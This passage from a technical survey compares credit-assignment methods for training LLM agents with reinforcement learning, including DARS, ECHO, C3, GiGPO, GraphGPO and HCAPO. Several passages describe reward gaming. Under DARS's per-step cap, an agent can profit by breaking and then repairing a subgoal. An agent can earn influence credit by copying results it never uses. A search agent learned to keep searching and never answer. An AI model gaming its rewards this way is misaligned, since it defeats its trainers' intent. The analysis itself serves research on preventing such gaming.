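
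### What a one-turn view misses

CIPO measures a result's influence only on the next turn. In the two-record problem, an agent that has read the first record should open the second whatever the first contains. The first result may therefore have no influence on that decision, and the agent uses it a turn later, when it compares the two records. CIPO also adds up later scores, so it can still reward the first call, but it would reward an irrelevant earlier call in the same way.

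The agent could also earn influence credit just by writing "the first record contains an A", since that sentence is much less likely when the result is hidden. Such notes can be useful, but the agent can copy a result without using it.

When Guo and colleagues extended the measurement to every later step with the 3-billion-parameter model, the average score fell from 45.6 to 34.2. They suggest that the longer measurement mixes the effect of one result with those of later searches and reasoning. The measurement can also understate a result's influence if the agent has written down what the result contained, because the agent can then work from the note and hiding the original changes little.

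### DARS: credit along a graph of subgoals

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DARS, a method that represents a task's requirements as subgoals, some of which are prerequisites for others. In an online shop, the agent has to choose the right type of product before choosing its size or scent, while staying under a price limit is a separate requirement.

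After each attempt, a language model called the annotator lists what happened to the subgoals at every step. A step can verify a subgoal, break it or repair it. Repairing a subgoal removes the error but doesn't establish the subgoal again, so the same step or a later one must also verify it. A fixed formula then gives the attempt a progress score:

Φ = (1/M) × Σ Sᵢ × wᵢ

M is the number of subgoals, and Sᵢ is 1 if subgoal i is verified and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is 1 if none of the subgoal's prerequisites is broken. Otherwise it is e^(−λd), where d is the number of links back to the nearest broken prerequisite and λ controls how steeply the weight falls as d grows. A step's credit is the change in Φ.

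Chen and colleagues illustrate this with four subgoals. Both c₁ and c₂ are prerequisites for c₃, and c₃ is a prerequisite for c₄. If all four are verified, the score is 1. Breaking c₁ lowers it to

(1 + e^(−λ) + e^(−2λ)) / 4

which is about 0.38 when λ is 1. The contributions are:

| Situation (λ = 1) | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All verified | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c₁ broken | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
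| c₁ repaired but not verified again | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| c₁ repaired and verified | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The independent subgoal c₂ keeps its full credit throughout. Repeating the work on c₂ would earn nothing, because its state wouldn't change.

The length of the gap between a result and its use doesn't matter here. For the two-record problem, the subgoals might be to read the first record, read the second and answer correctly. Reading the first record would raise the score by a third, even if the agent reads the second one 20 turns later or rarely reads it. DARS can therefore reward an enabling call before the agent has learned to use its result. It bases this reward on the task's dependencies and doesn't check whether the agent's later steps used the result.

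### How well DARS works

Chen and colleagues added DARS to GiGPO, which compares actions that different attempts took from the same situation. In each comparison below, the scores are success rates or percentages of right answers:

| Task and model | GiGPO | GiGPO with DARS |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 86.9 | 96.9 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 98.1 | 98.6 |
| WebShop, 7B | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Search questions held out from training, 7B | 39.5 | 41.6 |

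The ten-point gain on ALFWorld depends on when training stops. After 200 steps the two methods were almost level, at 90.2 and 91.0. GiGPO then got worse while DARS eventually improved, and the table shows the scores at step 500. These are single training runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance. On WebShop, the DARS agent continued from the trained GiGPO agent. When GiGPO got the same amount of extra training, DARS's lead fell from 4.2 points to 1.5.

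The ablations are more informative about the graph itself. In one, Chen and colleagues set λ to 0, so work that depended on an unrepaired error kept its full credit. Success on ALFWorld fell from 92.0% to 86.0% at 1.5B, in a shorter set of runs, and from 98.6% to 95.2% at 7B. In a separate comparison at 1.5B, giving such work no credit at all was worse still:

| Credit for work that depends on an error | Success |
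|---|---|
| Full (λ = 0) | 90.2% |
| Mildly reduced (λ = 0.5) | 94.3% |
| Reduced (λ = 1) | 91.4% |
| None (λ = ∞) | 84.2% |

Some work done after an error may still be useful, or partial credit may soften the annotator's mistakes. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Replacing WebShop's graph of requirements with a chain, in which every subgoal depended on all the earlier ones, lowered success from 63.2% to 49.0%. With the chain, a mistake about the product's size, for example, could reduce the credit for finding one at the right price. Assuming that every subgoal depends on all the earlier ones is evidently a bad approximation for this task.

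On search questions, the agent trained with only the credit from the graph eventually made three searches every time, never answered, and scored 0%. With only the extra reward terms for committing to an answer, it stopped searching and scored 24.6%. With both, it scored the 41.6% in the table above. When evidence earns credit, an agent can learn to keep collecting it without answering, even if all of it is relevant.

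### The annotator behind the graph

All of this depends on a model reading the transcript correctly. For search questions, Chen and colleagues give this model the gold answer and tell it whether the attempt succeeded. Six reviewers checked 54 of the model's ALFWorld annotations, chosen to include difficult cases, and judged 63% correct, 22% slightly wrong and 15% seriously wrong.

The annotator is also more consistent in labeling progress than recovery. When it labeled 1,000 failed attempts twice, the chance-corrected agreement between the two readings was 0.84 for verified subgoals, 0.68 for broken ones and 0.59 for repairs. A smaller annotator trained to copy it gave similar results in training, so the task may not need a very large model.

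The layout of the transcript affects which step gets credit. In 200 search attempts, the annotator at first never credited a verified fact to the query that had found it. It usually credited the following turn, where the result appeared. After Chen and colleagues displayed each action together with its result, the annotator credited 54% of these facts to the right query.

Another weakness is that an agent might gain credit by breaking a subgoal and then repairing it. The plain formula prevents this because the changes in Φ cancel, but most of the experiments capped the credit for a single step at 0.3 in either direction. In the four-subgoal example, the agent would then lose 0.3 instead of 0.62 for breaking c₁. It would get back 0.3 for repairing it in one step and 0.25 for verifying it in the next, a net gain of 0.25. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cap removes the guarantee.

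### ECHO: dividing the blame for an error

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, deal with this problem directly. Their method, ECHO, follows the use of bad results through an attempt. In their example, a user asks for item A and wants to pay only by gift card. The agent takes five steps:

1. It selects item B, whose identifier is K72.
2. It checks whether K72 is in stock.
3. A tool result has now revealed the mismatch, but the agent continues with K72.
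4. It switches to item A.
5. It pays by credit card.

ECHO sorts such steps into four types. Steps 1 and 5 are new errors. Step 2 is an inherited consequence, because the agent used a wrong identifier but couldn't yet see that it was wrong. Step 3 is a missed correction, because the information was present but didn't influence the step as it should have. Step 4 is a successful correction.

A judge model first reads the whole attempt to find possible errors and trace their effects. It then assesses up to eight actions separately, using only the information the agent had at the time. This is meant to keep it from judging a reasonable step careless in hindsight. An action is penalized for introducing a new error or failing to correct an earlier one, and rewarded for a successful correction. It is neither penalized nor rewarded for the consequences of earlier errors. The final reward still applies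 to every step.

Steps 1 and 3 both contributed to the wrong item staying in the order. ECHO counts that consequence once and gives each step half of it. Each step can also get a penalty for its own bad decision. Without this rule, a mistake that passed through ten careless steps would count ten times.

ECHO limits the credit an agent can get for repairing its own mistake. In the experiments, the agent could receive at most half of a mistake's penalty as credit for all its repairs of that mistake together. Suppose the agent loses 0.2 for choosing item B and would normally get 0.3 for fixing the order. Without the limit, it would gain 0.1 overall by making and repairing the mistake. With the limit, it gets only 0.1 for the repair, so it still loses 0.1 overall. The limit doesn't apply to outside errors, such as a service failure, because the agent couldn't have caused them in order to collect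 the credit.

This accounting applies to one attempt at a time, and the guarantee doesn't fully extend to what the agent learns, because the same weights control many choices. If a change in the weights makes an error slightly more likely and its repair much more likely, the credit for repairs can outweigh the penalty for errors. Diao and colleagues give an example where, with their settings, this happens when the repair is more than four times as sensitive to the change as the error.

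The equal shares are also a convention. Suppose an attempt contains two errors and fails. If each error alone was enough to cause the failure, correcting only one would achieve nothing, so the corrections are complements. If the failure required both errors, correcting either would have saved the attempt, so the corrections are substitutes. The transcript is the same in both cases, so one would have to rerun the task with one of the errors removed to tell them apart.

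### Does dividing the blame help?

Diao and colleagues trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 92 customer-service tasks. At each size, ECHO had the best score on five of six tests of tool use. Its lead over the best rival ranged from 0.4 to 8.1 points. The rivals were mostly agents that other groups had trained in other environments, so these scores don't show how much the credit rules contributed.

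A comparison between versions of the 8-billion-parameter agent is better evidence. The simpler rules penalised the first error, a random error or every error, and the table shows whichever did best on each test:

| Training | τ²-Bench (customer service) | BFCL, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 28.9 |
| Final reward only | 31.1 | 40.4 |
| Best simpler rule | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| ECHO | 40.6 | 49.2 |

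Step credit accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement on τ²-Bench and a little over two fifths on BFCL. Much of that came from simply penalising errors, and the more careful accounting added another 3 to 4 points. When Diao and colleagues removed ECHO's components one at a time, the separate assessment of what the agent could see mattered most and the limit on repair credit mattered least. This suggests that agents gaining credit from their own mistakes may not have been a serious problem in these tasks.

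ECHO does little for the first of the two records. The only positive credit it gives to individual steps is for corrections, so a sound enabling call can still get positive credit only from the final reward. ECHO can, however, protect a reasonable step from blame when an earlier result was wrong and the agent could not have known.

### TRACER: what would it cost to lose a result?

When the transcript of a long task becomes too long, the program has to shorten it and may cut results the agent still needs. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a small network to decide how much of each tool result to keep. (TRACER is unrelated to TRACE, which measures progress towards a gold answer.) They did not change the agent itself, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked as a data analyst for an e-commerce company.

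The training reward goes up when the agent answers correctly. It goes down with the number of tokens used and with any extra tool calls after a cut, since these suggest that the agent had to fetch something again. A second model learns to predict the later cost of each decision. For result i, the credit is

value of the tokens saved − (predicted cost after the cut − predicted cost with result i kept in full)

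This prediction covers turns beyond the next one, so it can reflect that a table description read early in a session will matter for a much later query.

On 40 questions not used in training, TRACER used 29% to 46% fewer tokens than keeping everything, depending on how the program shortened the text. Simple rules, such as keeping recent results, often used more tokens than keeping everything because the agent repeated so many calls. Training with the predictions of later cost raised the share of right answers by 2.2 to 4.8 points compared with training on the reward alone.

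Lin, Wu and colleagues also checked the predictions against real outcomes. They restarted the agent from saved points, once with the planned cuts and once with one result restored in full, and repeated each pair three times. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.66 (1 would be perfect agreement), and the credit matched the direction of the measured effect in 84% of cases. The other estimates of influence and dependence described here had no comparable test.

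The harm in question comes from losing the text, and it can be much smaller than the harm from never having made the call. With summarisation, the network learned to keep about 65% of a database query's output but only 48% of a date lookup's. An answer might depend just as much on the date, but the agent can easily look it up again.

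## What would have happened without this call?

TRACER tested its predictions by restarting an agent from saved points and comparing runs with and without one tool result. A trainer can use the same kind of comparison to define a call's credit. The trainer makes two copies of an attempt as it stood just before the call. One copy makes the call, the other does something else, and both continue to the end. The call's credit is the difference between their final rewards, averaged over enough repeats to cancel out luck. Researchers call this counterfactual credit because one of the two runs never happened in the original attempt.

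This definition credits an enabling call for whatever it made possible, however much later. It needs no judge or list of clues, but the second run is hard to get.

### The replacement and the continuation

Zhang writes the credit for an action a as

Δ = E[R(run with a) − R(run with a′)]

where R is the final reward, a′ is the replacement action, and both runs start from the same state. The number means little until someone specifies a′ and what happens afterwards, including which policy continues and how the result is scored.

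The two-record problem shows how much depends on this. Suppose the agent opens the first record half the time, and then opens the second with probability p. The credit for opening the first record is:

| What replaces the call | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at once | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| What the agent does on average | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| Opening the second record first | 0 | 0 | 0 |

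The middle row is the advantage. The zeros in the last row depend on the agent being just as likely to go on to the other record whichever it opens first. They correctly indicate that the two records are equally good places to start, not that opening one is useless.

The choice of row matters less for training than it seems to. If the trainer subtracts the same comparison value from every action available at that point, including guessing, that value is a baseline and doesn't change the differences between actions. The choice of column does matter, because if a stronger model carries on from the first record, the call earns close to 0.5 even if the agent in training couldn't have used the result.

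### Leave-one-out credit and Shapley values

A trainer can also take a finished attempt and estimate how likely a right answer would have been with only some of the tool results. A result's leave-one-out credit is the drop in the probability of a right answer when only that result is removed. Its Shapley value, a concept from a 1953 paper on game theory, is the average change in that probability when the result is added, taken over every order in which the results could be added one at a time.

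In the two-record problem, removing either record lowers the chance of success by 0.5, so the leave-one-out credits add up to 1.0, although the two records together raised that chance by only 0.5. Shapley values average each record's contribution over the two possible orders. Whichever record comes first adds nothing and the other adds 0.5, so each record gets 0.25 and the credits add up to the correct total of 0.5.

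Here is the same calculation for two other pairs of results. The last column is the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains.

| Pair of results | Chance of being right with none, either one, both | Leave-one-out credit, each | Shapley value, each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (the two records) | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| Independent | 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
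| Substitutes (two pages with the same fact) | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

Leave-one-out credit works for questions about a single change, such as whether the agent could have skipped this call, given everything else it did. Both zeros in the last row are correct answers to that question. But if a trainer discouraged both calls because of these zeros, the agent would no longer get the fact.

Complements have the opposite problem if a trainer uses leave-one-out credits as rewards. Suppose an agent starts with a 20% chance of success. Two complementary calls raise it to 60%, but only together, and another call raises it to 90% by itself. Each of the two complementary calls gets a reward of 0.4, for a total of 0.8, while the better call gets only 0.7.

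Shapley values are suited to dividing a fixed total because they always add up to it. But they don't show how the results are related. All six Shapley values in the table, for example, are 0.25. They also average over orders that can't happen, such as an agent searching for where Buzzcocks formed before it has learned the band's name. Each additional call doubles the number of subsets, so 20 calls have more than a million. According to Zhang, SCAR, a method for dividing credit among the parts of a written solution, therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets.

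### Restoring the situation and branching

Zhang states the conditions under which the average difference between two runs is an unbiased estimate of the credit. The trainer must restore the same effective state (everything that affects what happens next) before each run. Both actions must be possible in that state, and both runs must use the same continuation policy, scoring and sources of randomness.

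Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, apply this to teams of language models that work through a shared transcript. At each message, their method, C3 ("credit assignment by counterfactual continuation"), samples several alternatives from the same model. For each one, it resets the team to the transcript before that message, inserts the alternative, and lets the team finish the task. An alternative's credit is its average reward minus the average for the other alternatives. If four alternatives average 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their credits are +0.67, 0, 0 and −0.67.

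C3 was tested on a two-agent chain, in which one model writes a plan and the other solves the problem. It ranked alternatives using four continuations of each, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 separate continuations. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room to do better. For a critic trained on the same attempts, the correlation with the reference was 0.29. Training with C3 also beat the stronger of two rival methods by 8.3 points on a mathematics test, over five training runs.

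These teams wrote between 2 and 10 messages per task, and their programs recorded everything the models read. Chen and colleagues distinguish three situations that a trainer might face elsewhere:

- **Recorded.** The transcript contains everything relevant, including tool results and memory, and the program restores all of it. A search agent with a fixed document collection can meet this condition.
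- **Resampled.** Something random happens again from the same odds. The estimate is noisier but still unbiased.
- **Hidden state.** Something that affects the outcome is neither recorded nor resampled, such as a live website that has changed since. There is no guarantee.

A coding agent's trainer can often save a copy of the whole machine, but can't undo an email the agent has sent. Zhang adds that feeding a transcript back into a model doesn't exactly recreate its internal state. A trainer can measure the resulting noise by running identical branches several times.

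C3 replaces a message with another that the same model might have written. Deleting the message would be simpler, but the other models would then read a transcript with a gap. Chen and colleagues prove that deletion can introduce a bias that more runs don't reduce. The bias is equal for all the alternatives at one point, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it can distort comparisons between points. Leave-one-out credit for tool results has the same weakness if the program just deletes the text.

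### What branching costs

With four alternatives, four continuations each and a success rate near 50%, Chen and colleagues' formula gives each credit a standard deviation of about 0.29. That is precise enough to tell a strong message from a weak one, but far too imprecise for the first record when p is 0.1, where opening it is only 0.05 better than guessing. Detecting that difference takes about 1,600 continuations, 800 of each kind. Outcome training needs the same number, because restoring the state removes only the luck that comes before the call.

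Branching saves more sampling when the agent rarely reaches the point of interest. If the agent opens each record a tenth of the time, it needs about 400 complete attempts to get four in which it opens both. With branching, it needs about 10 attempts to get one transcript that contains the first record, then about 40 continuations of that transcript to get four in which it opens the second.

A tree-shaped rollout creates branches during ordinary data collection by having several attempts share their opening steps and then split. Each branch's score is the average result of the attempts that continue from it. If eight ten-step attempts share their first five steps, the program runs 45 steps instead of 80. *C-3PO* (2025), which is unrelated to C3, used such trees to train several cooperating agents for document retrieval. When every agent instead received the overall result of a single attempt,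 training became unstable, and the agents sometimes did worse than before reinforcement learning. That comparison removed both the tree and the credit based on it, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from better credit and how much from more varied data.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) applies replay to a search agent's decisions about what to look up, read and verify. On MuSiQue, removing the credit for searching lowered a joint score for the answer and its evidence by 1.2 points. Removing the credit for verifying lowered it by 1.1, and removing the credit for reading lowered it by 0.7. C3 produced better answers on all three of the paper's tests, but the new method found the complete evidence more often. The paper suggests that C3 optimises the final return, and that this affects the answer more than the evidence.

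### Why a log may not show even the sign

A trainer who can't restore an earlier state may still have thousands of recorded attempts. Zhang proves that these records may not be enough to tell whether a call helped or did harm, and gives an abstract example with one hidden variable.

A coding agent works on old and new machines in equal numbers, and the transcripts don't show which is which. Some setting outside the transcript makes the agent run an update on every old machine and on no new one. Every attempt succeeds. There are at least two explanations:

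| Would the attempt succeed? | Old, with update (seen) | Old, no update (never seen) | New, with update (never seen) | New, no update (seen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1: old machines need the update | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation 2: the update breaks new machines | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Under the first explanation, attempts would always succeed if the update ran everywhere and would succeed half the time if it never ran, so the update's credit is +0.5. Under the second, its credit is −0.5. Both explanations predict the same log, in which half the attempts include the update and all of them succeed. A longer log won't help, because the two columns that would distinguish the explanations never occur in it. One copy of an old machine and one of a new machine would be enough to tell which explanation is right.

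Ordinary outcome training mostly avoids this problem because the agent samples its actions based only on the transcript. That isn't guaranteed in logs from people or other systems. For those logs, Zhang requires that, among attempts in the same state, the choice of action is unrelated to how well each action would have turned out. Both actions must also sometimes occur.

### GiGPO: attempts that pass through the same state

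*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which avoids extra runs by using comparisons already available in the training attempts. When an agent attempts one task eight times, several attempts may reach the same web page or room. GiGPO collects every action taken from that state and compares the final rewards that followed, discounted by the number of steps remaining. It adds the normalised result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

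During training on ALFWorld, more than 65% of the states occurred more than once. The comparison added about half a second to each six-minute training iteration. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success rates averaged over three runs rose from 77.6% with GRPO to 90.8% on ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 72.8% on WebShop.

Recurring states are common in these tasks partly because the environments are small and partly because untrained agents loop back to earlier states. Early in training, over 20% of the groups contained ten or more visits, which is more than one per attempt. By the end, most groups had six to eight, because all the attempts followed nearly the same route. The states still recurred, but if the agent takes the same action there in every attempt, GiGPO has nothing to compare.

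When a state includes everything the agent has read, too few attempts share it. Suppose eight attempts choose between two equally likely actions at every turn, and different histories always lead to different states. After five turns, an attempt has a 20% chance of sharing its state with at least one of the other seven. After ten turns, the chance is 0.7%. A search agent has far more than two possible queries, so its transcripts can diverge at the first one. When no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching states that are similar but not identical.

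Ignoring part of the history makes matches more common but can bring back the hidden variable. For example, suppose the agent can open either record from a menu page. In some attempts it reaches the menu after reading the first record, and in others it has read nothing. If the program matches attempts by page alone, opening the second record will look like an excellent action, because in many of the attempts where the agent opened it, the agent had already read the first. Some of the first call's credit then goes to the second.

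### Merging attempts into one graph

GiGPO still scores an action by how the attempt it belongs to ended. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this misleads. Early in ALFWorld training, 22.0% of the steps in failed attempts made progress towards the goal, and 65.3% of the steps in successful attempts did not.

Their method, GraphGPO, merges all the attempts at a task into one map. Each distinct state is a point, and each action is an arrow to the state that followed. The program finds the shortest route from every point to success, using arrows from any attempt, and scores an action by

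r × ω^(d + c)

where r is the reward for success, d is the distance to success after the action, c is the action's cost, and ω is a number below 1. If no route leads to success, d is one more than the longest distance on the map. GraphGPO then compares the actions that leave the same state.

Feng and colleagues illustrate GiGPO with two attempts that pass through one page of search results in an online shop. In one, the agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. In the other, it clicks "next page" and never finds the product. With a cost of 1 per action and with both ω and GiGPO's discount set to 0.95, the normalised scores are:

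| Action from the results page | GRPO | GiGPO's comparison | GraphGPO's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | +1 | +0.60 | −0.29 |
| Right item | +1 | +0.81 | +1.34 |
| Next page | −1 | −1.41 | −1.05 |

GiGPO scores the right item higher only because the purchase followed it sooner. On the map, clicking the wrong item leaves the agent three steps from a purchase and clicking the right item leaves it one step away, so the wrong click scores below average. But GraphGPO adds the ordinary GRPO advantage with equal weight, which brings the wrong click's score back to +0.71.

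Cheng and colleagues trained agents with all three methods. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Task and model | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 77.9 | 90.9 | 92.7 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 83.3 | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 71.4 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| WebShop, 7B | 75.0 | 78.4 | 80.3 |
| Sokoban, 3B with images | 67.1 | 76.9 | 87.0 |

On ALFWorld, most of the benefit comes from comparing actions taken at shared states, and GraphGPO's map adds only 1 or 2 points. The map adds 10 points on Sokoban, where the whole puzzle is visible and each move has a fixed result. Building the map and computing the scores took 0.04% of the training time. GraphGPO has the same trouble with long transcripts as GiGPO, because a state that occurs only once gets no credit from the map.

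Distance is also a poor measure of what an agent has learned. In the two-record problem, all attempts at a task involve the same two records, and one attempt will probably guess right without opening either. On the map, that guess is a one-step route to success, so opening a record is a detour. The method works when progress means reaching a particular state, but the added GRPO advantage has to correct the map's distances when progress means finding something out.

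### HCAPO: judging an action in hindsight

A model can also predict the missing run. The most direct way is to prompt it to predict what the tool would have returned and what the agent would have done next. The result depends on the model's existing assumptions. For example, if the model assumes time zones don't matter, it will predict that skipping the time-zone check changes nothing.

Hindsight offers a way to avoid imagining the other run. By Bayes' rule,

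P(action | success) / P(action) = P(success | action) / P(success)

If an action is more common among successes than in general, taking it raises the chance of success by the same factor. Suppose the agent opens the first record half the time and follows up 90% of the time. Opening the record leads to success in 95% of cases, against 72.5% overall, which is a ratio of 1.31. The advantage of opening it, measured as the increase over the overall success rate, is 0.725 × (1.31 − 1) ≈ 0.225.

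The difficulty is in estimating the probability of an action given success. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), the original method from 2019 trained an extra model for this. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent itself. Their method, HCAPO, puts the successful outcome into the prompt and measures how probable the model now finds each action it took. It divides that score by the average score in the attempt, limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, and multiplies it by the discounted final reward. The normalised result is added credit on top of GRPO's. (Zhang describes both HCAPO and C3 as having a model generate the alternative run, but HCAPO generates none and C3 carries it out for real.)

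Dividing by the attempt's average is a rough substitute for dividing by P(action). Suppose an attempt has two one-token actions. The model would choose the first with probability 0.9 whether or not it knew the outcome, so its true ratio is 1. Knowing the outcome raises the second's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, so its true ratio is 3. HCAPO uses only the 0.9 and the 0.3. With its standard settings, the ratios come out at 1.11 and 0.89, which ranks the actions in the wrong order. Tan and colleagues set negative hindsight credit in successful attempts to zero, so the second action would lose its bonus but wouldn't be penalized. In failed attempts the reward is 0, so a useful call gets no separate credit.

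HCAPO also undervalues preparation. On ALFWorld, Tan and colleagues found that the model readily scored the final cleaning of an object as useful, but sometimes gave lower scores to going to a place or opening a container, without which the agent couldn't have cleaned anything. To correct this, they averaged each step's credit with the next step's. This raised success from 91.4% to 96.9% with the 7-billion-parameter model, but made almost no difference with the 1.5-billion-parameter model (87.0% and 87.2%). Like the look-ahead that Tao and colleagues use in TRACE, the averaging helps only when the preparation comes shortly before the step that depends on it.

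Without the averaging, HCAPO scored much higher than GRPO and about the same as GiGPO. HCAPO reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 90.8% and 72.8% for GiGPO. On search questions, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.3% with HCAPO and 47.2% with GiGPO, but HCAPO was slightly behind on two of the four multi-hop sets. The extra scoring took 8.3% of the training time, which is a reasonable overhead for a method that needs no recurring states, even if its scores are only loosely related to the ratio in the formula.

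### Removing a whole agent or tool

The same comparisons can be made for whole agents. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a Thinker, which writes out reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. Their method, CCPO, also runs the Solver without the Thinker and credits the Thinker with the difference in reward. The Thinker therefore gets no credit when the Solver would have been right anyway. CCPO makes no such comparison for the Solver, because without the Solver there is no answer.

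With GRPO, CCPO beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points on a mathematics test for all four models. Results on other tests were mixed. On one test, which probably has 40 questions, one model gained 15 points and another lost 12.5. Li and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, subtracting the Solver's solo reward leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, because the solo run doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The subtraction can help only by making the update less noisy, and GRPO already subtracts a baseline to do that, so small gains are about what one would expect.

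*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for assigning credit in teams where a planner hands out subtasks and workers use tools to complete them. The paper describes this credit as based on Shapley values, but it computes each worker's credit by leave-one-out, subtracting the reward with that worker masked from the attempt's reward. The planner gets a share of the average positive credit among its workers. On MuSiQue, the baseline scored 47.0. Adding credit only for the planner gave 47.6, adding it only for the workers gave 48.0, and the full method reached 50.8.

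The difference between the two rules affects how to interpret SHARP's other results. After training, 13.0% of the workers had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit, which leaves about 83% with none. The paper concludes that much of the tool use in such teams could be redundant or neutral. Some of it surely is, but leave-one-out also gives zero credit to two workers who find the same essential fact, while a true Shapley value would give both some credit.

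*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) estimates Shapley values to explain an agent's responses rather than to train the agent. The program runs the agent with different subsets of its tools and measures how similar each response is to the one it gives with all of them. With eight tools, this takes about 130 runs, roughly half the 256 possible subsets. Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity by 0.67 on average, and removing the lowest-scoring one lowered it by 0.05. Because the score is based on similarity rather than correctness, a tool that caused a mistake can also get a high score.

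Horovicz acknowledges that these scores don't capture synergy between tools or the order of the calls, and suggests measuring interactions between pairs. The last column of the earlier table shows this interaction for two results, with +0.5 for the two records and −0.5 for the duplicate pages. AgentSHAP would also have to vary individual calls, because the agent opens both records with the same tool, which gets a single score.

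## How can an agent learn from a whole trajectory without scoring its steps?

A trainer who can't tell which calls deserve credit can treat the trajectory as a single example. Training can make the model more likely to reproduce trajectories that succeeded, or raise their probability relative to ones that failed. Alternatively, a language model can read the trajectory and write a lesson to include in the prompt for later attempts, without changing the weights.

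### Imitating successful trajectories

Imitation training, usually called supervised fine-tuning, makes each token the agent wrote in a recorded trajectory more likely, given everything before it. These trajectories can come from a stronger agent or the model's own attempts, and trainers often filter them by result. For example, *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) trains software agents only on trajectories whose code passes all the unit tests.

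Demonstrations can teach an agent to make an enabling call before it knows how to use the result. If a stronger agent always opens both records in its demonstrations, the learning agent picks up both calls from the same examples, and nobody has to estimate how much the first call contributed.

An agent learns more slowly from its own successes. Suppose each round of training makes the agent act as it did, on average, in its successful attempts. In the two-record problem, let q be the chance that the agent opens the first record, and p the chance that it then opens the second. Attempts that open both records succeed twice as often as those that open only the first, so each round doubles the odds of opening the second record but multiplies the odds of opening the first by only 1 + p. If p and q both start at 0.1, six rounds raise p to 0.88 but q only to 0.45. As in outcome-only reinforcement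 learning, the agent is slow to learn to open the first record until it has learned to open the second.

Idle calls are as common in successful attempts as in others, so imitating the successes doesn't change, on average, how often the model makes them. A model that imitates a stronger agent also copies that agent's idle calls. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that every response in a training trajectory becomes a target, so the model is trained to reproduce redundant exploration even when the final patch works.

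### Cutting out the idle steps

The obvious remedy is to delete useless steps before training. *SynthAgent* (2025) does this for web agents by reviewing the complete trajectory for dead ends and repeated actions. Recognising useless steps is difficult, and two later studies compared ways of doing it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, worked with 6,196 trajectories of agents answering questions about images. A language model draws a graph with a link from one turn to another if the later turn uses something concrete from the earlier one, such as a name or a number, to reach the answer. A program then repeatedly removes any turn whose output no remaining turn uses. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *WebClipper*, built a similar graph of actions and facts for a web research agent, and rewrote the agent's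 reasoning wherever the cuts left a gap. Both also tried simply asking a model which turns were redundant. The scores are percentages of right answers:

| Test | No pruning | A model deletes turns it judges redundant | Pruning by dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sets of visual questions (Chen and colleagues) | 48.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |
| xbench-deepsearch (Wang and colleagues) | 71.3 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
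| BrowseComp (Wang and colleagues) | 41.0 | 22.0 | 42.7 |

For WebClipper, "no pruning" means the original agent without further training. The small gains from dependency pruning could be due to chance, but the pruning clearly reduced the agents' work. The visual agent's messages per question fell from 23.9 to 15.9, and the web agent's tool-call rounds on BrowseComp fell from 63.7 to 56.5.

Direct deletion causes larger losses. Chen and colleagues found that if a deleted turn supplied a fact that later turns still mention, the model learns to cite sources it never opened. Their deletion method protected names that appear in the final answer, but an enabling result may not appear there. The answer to the *Love Bites* question is "Bolton", so the method would not protect the search that found Buzzcocks.

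Dependency pruning may remove a search that ruled out a candidate, because Chen and colleagues leave out links that record only that an earlier step was unhelpful. *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) turns a successful trajectory into a plan and has the agent carry out the plan, rather than editing the record. The resulting demonstration is cleaner, and all of its tool results are real.

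### Preferring a success to a failure

Imitation ignores failed attempts. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, introduced an early method for using them, called ETO (Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization). The agent first imitates expert trajectories, then attempts the same tasks itself. Whenever its reward differs from the expert's, the two trajectories form a pair, with the better one as the winner. Training minimises

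−log σ( β log [π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − β log [π(loser) / π_ref(loser)] )

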